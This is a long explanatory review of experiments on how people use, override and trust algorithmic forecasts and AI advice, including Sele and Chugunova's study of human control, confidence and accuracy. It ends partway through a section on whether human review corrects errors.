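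These results depend on participants having no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may raise accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. For example, a counsellor who has heard that a student missed a term through illness might need to move a forecast by 25 percentiles, which a limit of 2 percentiles would prevent.

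### When people prefer algorithmic advice

Other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that its participants either preferred the model or were indifferent when they had not seen it perform. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, the algorithm group moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the other group moved 30%.

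People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice in less objective tasks. The weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for human advice when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

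The results on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than those names suggest. Participants in these experiments did not see the algorithm's past errors, whereas seeing such errors lowered uptake in the 2015 studies. They also decided how far to move towards the advice, and someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate might well refuse to be bound by it.

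Another part of the difference comes from what people can choose instead of the model. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no practice and had to choose which forecast would determine their pay. In the group offered another participant's forecast as the alternative, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% in the group whose alternative was their own forecast. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, but people had more confidence in their own forecasts than in a stranger's. Much of the resistance to a model may therefore come from people's opinion of themselves.

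Expertise also affects how much people use an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people working in US national security with 301 members of the public. Each participant estimated a weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the experts gave little weight to either. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received algorithmic advice. However, the accuracy result rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that did take place. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these experts discounted advice than that doing so made them worse forecasters in general.

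Even people who prefer algorithmic advice can give it too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 others, so the best response was to adopt it almost entirely. Participants gave it a weight of only 0.34. They gave less weight, 0.24, to advice from one randomly chosen person, but this was closer to the ideal weight for such advice.

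### Replication and other kinds of control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of control on a new task, in which 280 people predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The scheme rented out an average of 190 an hour, and the model was typically off by 80. Without control, 51% of participants chose the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. With control, the average error fell from 128 to 110 bicycles.

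Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day. The charts made little difference to uptake, which was 64% with them and 60% without. Errors were slightly smaller with the charts, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. They also didn't check whether participants had studied the charts. The result gives little support for using explanations in place of control, though a more interactive explanation might do better.

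The table compares the share of people choosing the model in each experiment.

| Experiment | Alternative to the model | What people knew about its errors | Uptake if they could not change it | Uptake with limited adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another person's forecast | Nothing | 88% | Not offered |
| Logg and colleagues | Their own forecast | Nothing | 66% | Not offered |
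| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Their own forecasts | The average error | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Their own forecasts | The average error | 47% | 68–71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary study | Their own forecasts | The average error | 46% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Their own forecasts | The average error | 51% | 74% |

Study 1 found a gain of more than 40 points, while the other three experiments on limited adjustment found gains of 21 to 24. A designer should probably expect a gain nearer the lower figures, but these are uncertain too. In the bicycle experiment, for example, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 36 points. Uptake varies much less when people have control than when they don't, so the gain depends mainly on how unwilling they are to use the algorithm without it. All the participants were students or members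 of the public using statistical models to forecast numbers, and professionals using other kinds of systems may respond differently.

Designers can also offer control over the process instead of the outcome. One version, which Bohlen and colleagues attribute to Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), lets people choose the algorithm used to train the model. This avoids harmful overrides because nobody changes individual forecasts. But people may choose an algorithm that produces a worse model, which would raise the average error across all cases.

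None of these experiments charged people a fee for keeping control, though declining the model cost them money. In the first 2015 study, participants would have earned an average of $1.38 from their own forecasts and $1.78 from the model's. This 40-cent difference doesn't measure how much they valued control, because they didn't know the difference when they chose. Measuring that value would require offering people control at a stated price.

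The experiments also do not compare free and limited adjustment on equal terms. In the bicycle experiment, average errors were 100 with free adjustment and 110 with limited adjustment, and the difference was not statistically significant. But everyone with free adjustment saw the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of those offered limited adjustment declined the model and forecast without seeing it. This advantage for free adjustment could hide the harm done by larger overrides. Study 1 had the same design, so neither experiment shows how many people would choose a freely adjustable model if they could also refuse it. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants that choice.

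## An experiment that measured use, confidence and accuracy together

In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova ran an experiment in Switzerland with the forecasting task and statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. They recorded how often people chose the model, how confident people were in the predictions they submitted, and how far those predictions were from the truth. People who could change the model's predictions chose the model more often and felt more confident, but the predictions they submitted were slightly less accurate.

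### How the experiment worked

Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 people to full delegation and 184 to free adjustment. Everyone predicted the mathematics percentiles of the same 20 American students, in four blocks of five. Before each block, participants chose whether the recommendations would come from the model or from another person. Under free adjustment, the answer box already contained the recommended number.

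The human recommendations came from an earlier session with 200 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Sele and Chugunova used only recommendations within 2 percentiles of the model's, so participants saw almost the same number whichever source they chose, though they didn't know this. They knew that both sources relied on the nine facts in the student's profile and were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, so a preference for the model could not come from any stated difference in accuracy.

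Participants received 5 Swiss francs for taking part and a bonus based on one randomly chosen prediction. The bonus was 15 francs if that prediction was within 5 percentiles of the truth, and it fell by 3 francs for each further 5 percentiles, reaching zero beyond 25. The average bonus was 6.10 francs. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy, because people who use such systems often can't check a prediction straight away. This meant they never saw the model make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, seeing a model make mistakes had put people off using it.

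People with control knew from the start that they would receive recommendations from their preferred source only 60% of the time, and from the other source 40% of the time. Sele and Chugunova did this to test whether people handle recommendations better when they have picked the source themselves, and found no good evidence that they do. Participants changed 62% of recommendations from a source they had chosen and 65% from one they hadn't, but this difference did not persist in further analysis. The changes were also similar in size and accuracy.

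### How often people chose the algorithm

Under full delegation, participants chose the model 66% of the time, although they knew the other source was equally accurate. With control, they chose it 73% of the time. Most of the difference came from people with control who preferred the model in every block.

This gain of 7 percentage points is much smaller than the gains of 21 points or more in the experiments on limited adjustment. One reason may be that both sources came with control, so people who wanted a say in the result could also get it by choosing the other person's predictions. A general wish for control would therefore not favour the model. The 7 points measure only the difference between what control added to the model's appeal and what it added to the other person's. In the supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, control increased the appeal of both by about the same amount,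 which would imply a difference close to zero. However, people in that study chose between a source and their own forecasts, so the comparison is not exact.

The 60% rule may also have affected people's choices. Under full delegation, choosing the model guaranteed its forecasts, whereas with control it only raised the chance of getting them from 40% to 60%. Because the choice made one-fifth as much difference to what people with control received, they may have given it less thought, which could have raised or lowered the share choosing the model. The rule also makes the 73% figure a measure of preference rather than use. People with control received the model's recommendations in only about 55% of blocks, fewer than people under full delegation did.

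The statistical evidence for the gain may be weaker than it looks. Sele and Chugunova report a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if control had no effect. Treating all 1,168 choices as independent gives roughly this value, but each person made four choices, and some people always chose the same source. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.1. However, Sele and Chugunova got the same result from a regression that controlled for the block and participants' characteristics.

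People with control could choose the model and then ignore its number, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people were willing to let the model decide.

### Confidence in the predictions

At the end of the experiment, people with control rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 under full delegation (p = 0.008). The difference did not depend on which source the recommendations came from. Sele and Chugunova say that this matches the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, but the earlier evidence is weaker. The effect in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3 was not statistically significant, and there were no notable differences between groups in their Studies 1 and 2.

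It is unclear what the ratings measured. Participants also rated their confidence in the two sources, giving the model 57 and the other person 46, although they knew both were equally accurate. Under full delegation, the submitted predictions were the recommendations themselves, so a consistent participant would have rated them between the two sources, but the average rating was 41, lower than either. Some people may have thought the question was about their own forecasting ability, or may have been unwilling to express confidence in numbers they had no part in producing. In either case, some of the 7-point difference would reflect whether people felt the predictions were their own, rather than how accurate they thought the predictions were.

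Ratings of this kind also cannot show whether people were overconfident, but control did make people more confident without making their predictions more accurate. Participants received no feedback, so nothing in the experiment could have corrected this.

### What the changes did to accuracy

The average error was 17.4 percentiles under full delegation and 18.0 with control (p = 0.04). People under full delegation could not change the recommendations, and the two sources gave almost identical numbers, so 17.4 is in effect the error of the recommendations. The extra 0.6 with control is the harm from overrides, called d in the accounting.

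The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the p-value, the true figure could plausibly be between almost zero and about 1.2 percentiles. On the bonus schedule, 0.6 percentiles is worth less than half a franc, so participants had little financial reason to leave the recommendations alone.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, although Sele and Chugunova had been concerned that filling in the answer beforehand would encourage people to approve it without thinking. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero. If every change had moved the prediction further from the truth, the average error would have risen by 6.9 percentiles. It rose by less than a tenth of that, because helpful changes nearly cancelled out harmful ones. Even random changes would have raised the error somewhat by worsening predictions that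 were already close to the truth, so the increase is not evidence that people made any systematic mistake.

Filling in the answer may still have limited how far people moved from it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing in two experiments. People judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments. Sele and Chugunova always showed the recommendation first, so they could not test the effect of timing.

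People changed the model's recommendations as often as the other person's, but their changes to the model's were about 0.9 percentiles smaller (10.5 compared with 11.4). In a blog post about the experiment, Sele and Chugunova write that people were less likely to adjust algorithmic recommendations, but the paper supports only the difference in size. They call this difference automation bias. The term doesn't strictly apply, because participants had no other information showing that a recommendation was wrong. Since the two sources gave nearly the same numbers, giving the model's more weight is closer to algorithm appreciation.

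The final predictions were off by 18.3 percentiles when the recommendation came from the model and by 17.7 when it came from the other person. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people may find algorithmic recommendations particularly hard to correct. But the difference was not statistically significant, so this is little more than a hypothesis.

### Why people did not catch the largest errors

A reviewer who makes the average forecast slightly worse might still be worth having if she catches the worst mistakes. To test whether participants did this, Sele and Chugunova compared the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, with the rest. Participants changed 60% of the recommendations with large errors and 64% of the others (p = 0.02). Their changes were also smaller when the error was large, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. The pattern was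 the same when Sele and Chugunova used the exact size of the error instead of two groups. They conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

The participants may have had no way of knowing when to change a forecast. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, so they could spot a large error only if the model had weighed those facts badly. Suppose the model forecasts the 70th percentile for a student who ends up at the 40th because he had a fever on the day of the test. His profile would look just like those of students who scored around the 70th percentile, so even a careful monitor would have no reason to change the forecast.

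Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can blame poor results on bias only if participants had the information a perfectly rational person would need to identify the best decision. For example, taking an umbrella because of the weather forecast is not necessarily a bad decision if it stays dry. Of the 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed, 39 claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to support the claim.

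By this standard, the Swiss experiment shows that people did not catch the largest errors, but it doesn't show that they could have. They had no past profiles with true scores to help them learn when the model tends to go wrong. Many were probably also unfamiliar with American schools, since Sele and Chugunova had to explain items in the profiles such as Advanced Placement tests.

Hullman and colleagues also advise researchers to evaluate decisions by the same rule that determines participants' pay. Sele and Chugunova measured average error, but paid nothing for predictions more than 25 percentiles off. Reducing an error from 40 percentiles to 30 would therefore improve accuracy but earn the participant nothing. Someone trying to maximise her bonus might reasonably make different predictions from someone trying to minimise her average error.

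The comparison also depends on very few students. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, so only about five had large errors, and participants may have left those five alone for other reasons. For instance, they were less likely to change recommendations that were very low (below 42) or very high (above 65.5). If several of the five fell in those ranges, that alone could account for the 4-point difference. Solving this problem would require more student profiles, not just more participants.

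People were more likely to leave a recommendation alone when it had a large error, so comparing changed predictions with unchanged ones is misleading. The recommendations people changed ended up about 0.6 percentiles closer to the truth than those they left alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it does not show that the changes helped. The comparison with full delegation is more reliable because the ability to make changes was assigned at random and both groups saw the same students.

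### Why control improved accuracy in one experiment and reduced it in another

Dietvorst and colleagues found that offering people limited control made their forecasts more accurate overall, while Sele and Chugunova found that free adjustment made them less accurate. These results are compatible, because people who turned down the model had different alternatives. In the earlier experiments, they used their own, worse forecasts. In the Swiss experiment, they received another person's forecasts, which Sele and Chugunova had selected to be as accurate as the model's. Greater uptake of the model therefore could not reduce the average error, and the overrides slightly increased it.

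Outside the laboratory, the alternative is often less accurate than the model. Combining figures from the two experiments gives a rough idea of how much less accurate it has to be for control to be worthwhile. In Study 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues, 47% of people chose the model without control and 70% chose it with limited adjustment. If overrides add 0.6 percentiles of error, as they did in the Swiss experiment, the inequality becomes

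(0.70 − 0.47) × (h − a) > 0.70 × 0.6

The right side is 0.42, so control lowers the average error if the error of people working alone exceeds the model's by more than about 1.8 percentiles. The table shows the result for several values of this difference.

| Unaided error minus model's error | Gain from extra uptake | Loss from overrides | Effect of control on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 higher |
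| 1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.19 higher |
| 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 | About the same |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 lower |
| 6.3 | 1.45 | 0.42 | 1.03 lower |

The last row uses the difference between people's own forecasts and the unchanged model in the second round of Study 3. At that difference, control would reduce the average error by about 1 percentile.

This calculation only illustrates the method, because it combines two experiments with different participants. The uptake figures come from people who could adjust forecasts by at most 10 percentiles, while the estimate of harm from overrides comes from people who could adjust them freely. The threshold also depends heavily on that harm. It doubles to about 3.7 percentiles if overrides add 1.2 percentiles of error, and rises to just over 6 if they add 2, about as much as free adjustment added in Study 3.

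The threshold is much higher if we use only the uptake figures from the Swiss experiment. Control raised uptake there by just 7 points, and people could change recommendations from either source, so the loss of 0.6 applied to everyone. If everyone had received the source they chose, control would have improved overall accuracy only if the other person's forecasts were more than about 8.6 percentiles worse than the model's. People who knew about such a large difference would probably have chosen differently, but the calculation shows that a designer gains little from control when most people already accept the system without it.

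### Evidence from other tasks and from professionals

Most participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and the participants' average age was 24. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better changes. They also argue that experts might rely less on the recommendations and so do worse, as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment seemed to.

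Sele and Chugunova describe their task as a simplified version of university or school admissions, but admissions staff may know more than the participants did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) gives the example of Virginia Tech, a US university that has announced a process in which human readers assess essays alongside an AI-supported scoring system, and trained admissions professionals make every final decision. Unlike the Swiss participants, these professionals may notice relevant things that the system's scores leave out, and whether they improve on the scores depends partly on this.

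Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a more recent experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's work with a deliberately incorrect grade. Some read that another teacher had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. When the grade was too lenient, the teachers corrected it about equally often in both cases. When it was too harsh, they corrected it less often if they thought it came from AI. Unlike the Swiss students, these teachers could judge the work for themselves, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

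Younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Sele and Chugunova's participants were also young, and 62% were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they might have deferred to the model more than an average group of professionals would. However, they changed its recommendations just as often as they changed the other person's.

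EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow recommendations from a system programmed to be fair as from one that was not. This failure differs from missing a large forecasting error, but it also suggests that replacing students with professionals would not be enough to make review effective.

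Human control has also reduced accuracy by much more than it did in the Swiss experiment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model's predictions to help them judge whether statements were truthful. The better model was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so they could add little to an accurate model and could greatly reduce accuracy by overruling it. With a much less accurate model, people were right 57% of the time, which was not a significant improvement on the model alone.

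These experiments use different tasks from the Swiss one, and none repeats its comparison of use, confidence and accuracy, so they do not replicate it. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) recommends changing one's mind only slightly after a new result in this field until independent, preregistered replications agree with it. He says that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read make their data public, and that many use small samples and flexible analyses. Collins doesn't discuss Sele and Chugunova's paper, but his advice seems sensible for an accuracy loss of 0.6 percentiles with a p-value of 0.04.

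### What Sele and Chugunova advise designers

Sele and Chugunova conclude that designers and lawmakers should not put a human in the loop of every automated decision by default. They see a trade-off between use and accuracy, and think the right balance depends on the setting. In their blog post, they say it may depend on how reliable the system is, how much expertise the monitor has, and whether the monitor can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. The accounting adds two more things to check: how many people would refuse the system if they had no control over it, and how accurate their decisions would be without it.

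They also warn that a system may use more information than a person can process. Monitors would then have to work with only part of the evidence or with too much of it, and either could make their changes more harmful. The Swiss experiment did not test this, because its participants saw all the facts that the model used.

Participants wanted human oversight. When Sele and Chugunova asked them how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and more than 30% chose 100. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people may not realise that oversight can reduce accuracy, or may accept some loss of accuracy to have it. Researchers could test these explanations by telling participants how much their changes had reduced accuracy and then asking the question again.

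## Experiments on confidence and whether it is deserved

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, giving people control raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100 against 41). This is confidence in a joint decision, which is different from a counsellor's confidence in herself or in the system. She is inclined to override the system if she is confident in herself and to accept its output if she is confident in the system. Her confidence in the joint decision affects what she does next, such as whether she asks a colleague to check it. An arrangement that raises confidence could therefore lead to more overrides, fewer overrides or less checking, depending on which kind it raises.

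### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

An older theory in human factors research is that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do it. Much of the early evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or with automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with this plant. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Because these figures include individual bias, they don't show how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains by itself.

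In the same plant, operators sometimes kept control when they should have given it up. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult. The others carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults disabled the automation. The account can explain this if the operators stayed confident in themselves despite their own failures. In that case, designers can't predict delegation from people's actual performance and have to ask them how well they think they perform.

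Findings from these simulations may also be fragile. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied trust with a similar task, and a 2021 replication got results inconsistent with theirs. Because the replication was of a related study, it doesn't refute the trust and self-confidence account, but more recent evidence is needed.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, review this research and describe several ways in which trust can fail to match what a machine can do. Trust can be too high or too low overall, which they call poor calibration (a term they apply to trust in general, not just to stated probabilities). It can have poor resolution, meaning that it barely changes when the machine's capability changes a lot. It can also lack specificity, as when someone trusts every function of a system equally although some work much better than others.

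### How beliefs about an AI system change

Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant. Participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with ten trials of each. Unknown to them, the assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated their own ability and the chance that the AI would be right next time.

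To judge whether people learned enough from each answer, the researchers needed to know how firmly they held their initial beliefs. They asked participants in advance what they would believe after seeing the AI get one answer right, or one wrong. Someone who starts at 60%, and says she would move to 64% or 54%, is treating her initial belief as if it summed up nine earlier answers. Bayes' rule then determines how far each new answer should move her:

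step = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the weight of the initial belief (9 in this example), and t is the number of answers seen so far.

Participants' beliefs rose after successes and fell after failures, but only about half as far as the rule requires. The main estimate was 0.52 of the full step, and other ways of handling inconsistent replies gave 0.47 to 0.49. Because these estimates pool successes and failures, they can't show whether people reacted more strongly to failures, as work on algorithm aversion might suggest. The benchmark also depends on people's guesses about how they would react. If those guesses were noisy, the estimate would fall below 1 even for someone who learned perfectly.

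When users adjust their beliefs in small steps, a large gap remains between an AI's accuracy and what they believe it to be. Suppose the person above watches the assistant get three out of ten grammar questions right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate of its accuracy would fall from 60% to 44%, but with half-sized steps it would fall only to 52%. The true figure is 30%. About two-thirds of the remaining 22-point gap would be there even if she followed Bayes' rule, because ten answers are not much evidence against a firmly held belief.

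People's initial beliefs were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. People who scored higher on AI literacy also started out more optimistic.

Biswas and colleagues also conclude that people carry beliefs over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another. Part of this may reflect some people rating everything highly, because the relationship was no longer significant when the researchers compared participants only with themselves. The random task order provides a cleaner test, which suggests that people do carry something over, but not much. People who had just used the assistant at 90% accuracy began the next task an estimated 5 points more optimistic than those who had just used it at 30%.

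Belief in the AI and self-confidence both predicted delegation. When the researchers analyzed the two together, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in belief in the AI and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant driver, but the two effects are close in size. This supports the older account, because the effects would be equal and opposite if only the gap between trust and self-confidence mattered. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between people may explain some of the relationship.

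### When people switch their answers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and its source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

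People switched their answers 23% of the time. Advice that is right about half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, so if people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

People switched most often for the human analyst when the source was described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when it was described as still in training. Describing the source as well tested raised switching by slightly under 2 percentage points for both. The effect is small, but the extra confidence was undeserved, because the sources described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

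Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores as a proxy for self-confidence. People who got no practice rounds right switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The difference fits the trust and self-confidence account, but a practice score also measures skill, and a skilled person has good reason to keep her answer however confident she feels.

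Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into one index. They estimated that people switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret the peak in the middle as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Few participants were near the top of the index, so the estimate there is uncertain.

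How people's switches affected their accuracy is better evidence of whether they switched for good reasons than how often they switched. Among people with low practice scores, those with little AI background corrected a mistake in only about half of the switches that could have helped or hurt their accuracy, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it, even if it makes them follow it less often.

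### Confidence in decisions made with help

Neither of these experiments asked people how confident they were in the final decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in simulated cases. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Average confidence was 16.60 alone, 16.36 with AI and 16.46 with the chart. These differences were not statistically significant, and the largest was about a tenth of the typical spread between participants. Accuracy was also about the same, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%.

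This is weak evidence that AI support leaves confidence unchanged. Daish and colleagues made exactly half of the recommendations correct to keep the advice balanced, so following it was no better than guessing. Participants may have noticed this and felt no surer. Daish and colleagues point out that earlier studies tended to find higher confidence with unexplained AI assistance. An experiment with an accurate system and more people could well find a difference.

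People who get help from a language model can still overestimate how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two preregistered studies, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first study, people with a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

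The model may not have caused this error, since people often overrate themselves without AI. Weak performers usually overrate themselves the most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared among people using the model. An organisation therefore could not assume that its best staff are the best judges of their own AI-assisted work.

People also misjudge how much they use AI and what they gain from it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted. Those who worked without AI took about as long as those who used it and reported slightly less mental effort, 1.99 against 2.11 on a seven-point scale. These results concern time and effort rather than accuracy, but they suggest that asking people how often they would use a system is a poor way to predict how often they will.

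Another error appears only when the help stops. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners tend to overestimate their understanding if they practise with support and then take a test without it. A counsellor who has worked with a good model for years may make the same mistake when it fails and she has to take over. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly describes research in which people mistake information from an outside system for their own competence. But that review looked only for negative effects, so it can't show how common they are.

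### How confidence can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose the district's system predicts whether each of 100 students will pass a course, and is right about 80 of them. Under full delegation, the counsellor gives each prediction a 75% chance of being right. The district then lets her change the predictions, and she reverses 20 of them. This corrects 8 mistakes and introduces 12, so accuracy falls to 76%. She now gives a 90% chance to the predictions she changed and 80% to those she left alone, which raises her average confidence to 82%.

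| Predictions | Number | Stated confidence | Share correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 100 | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| Free adjustment, all | 100 | 82% | 76% | +6 points |
| Left alone | 80 | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
| Changed | 20 | 90% | 40% | +50 points |

Comparing her stated probabilities with the outcomes shows that she has gone from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, though the change would look like a success in a survey of her confidence. She is too cautious about the predictions she left alone and far too sure of the ones she changed, and the averages hide most of this problem. To find it, the district would have to check calibration separately for overrides.

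Good calibration is not enough either. If she gave every prediction a 76% chance, she would be perfectly calibrated under free adjustment, but nobody could use her ratings to find the weak predictions, and full delegation would still be more accurate. The Brier score, which accounts for both problems, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and in this example the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

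### Whether designers should try to raise confidence

The best argument for raising confidence is that people abandon systems they don't trust. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, letting people adjust a model made them more satisfied with it. If people would otherwise use a much less accurate method, a designer might reasonably accept some overconfidence in return for greater use.

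Reviewers also need some confidence in themselves. A reviewer who always assumes that the machine knows better will never correct it, and she may find it hard to defend a decision she has to answer for. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The results suggest that people may feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine, but share responsibility when they work with a person. The experiment did not settle whether more confident people take this responsibility more seriously.

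People check less when they are confident. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored the automation more often when they didn't trust it, so designers who increase operators' trust may also reduce how often they monitor. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Joint confidence carries a similar risk, because someone who is sure of a decision has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

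These arguments support different kinds of confidence, and raising all of them at once could easily do harm. More trust in the system helps people who reject good output but hurts those who accept bad output. More self-confidence helps only if a person's overrides improve accuracy, and the counsellor's overrides in the example do not. Designers therefore need to know how accurate the system and its users are before deciding which kind of confidence to raise, and sometimes they should lower it instead. One way to do either is to show people their own record. The counsellor might reconsider her next override if she knew that only 8 of her last 20 had been right.

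## Experiments on whether human review corrects errors

A reviewer who changes an output may correct an error or introduce one. For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. For numerical forecasts, she can worsen more forecasts than she improves and still lower the average error if her improvements are large enough.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

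The table uses invented numbers to show what review could do to 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| Reviewer | Right before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Reverses a quarter of outputs at random | 80 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 65 |
| Reverses half of wrong outputs and a tenth of right ones | 80 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82 |
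| The same reviewer with a worse system | 60 | 20 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 74 |
| The same reviewer with a better system | 90 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 86 |

The reviewer in the last three rows is equally skilled each time. She is five times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, but she adds 14 points to the worst system's accuracy and takes 4 points off the best one's. If p is the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs she corrects and s the share of right outputs she spoils, review helps when

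(1 − p) × c > p × s

If a system is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy only if c, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, is more than nine times s, the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, c must be more than 99 times s. A reviewer who was useful when the district bought its system can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if c and s stay the same.

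For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. With the best system, only 5 of her 14 changes are right, so she adds 9 errors while correcting 5. An organisation that counted only the errors she corrected would wrongly think she was helping.

### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

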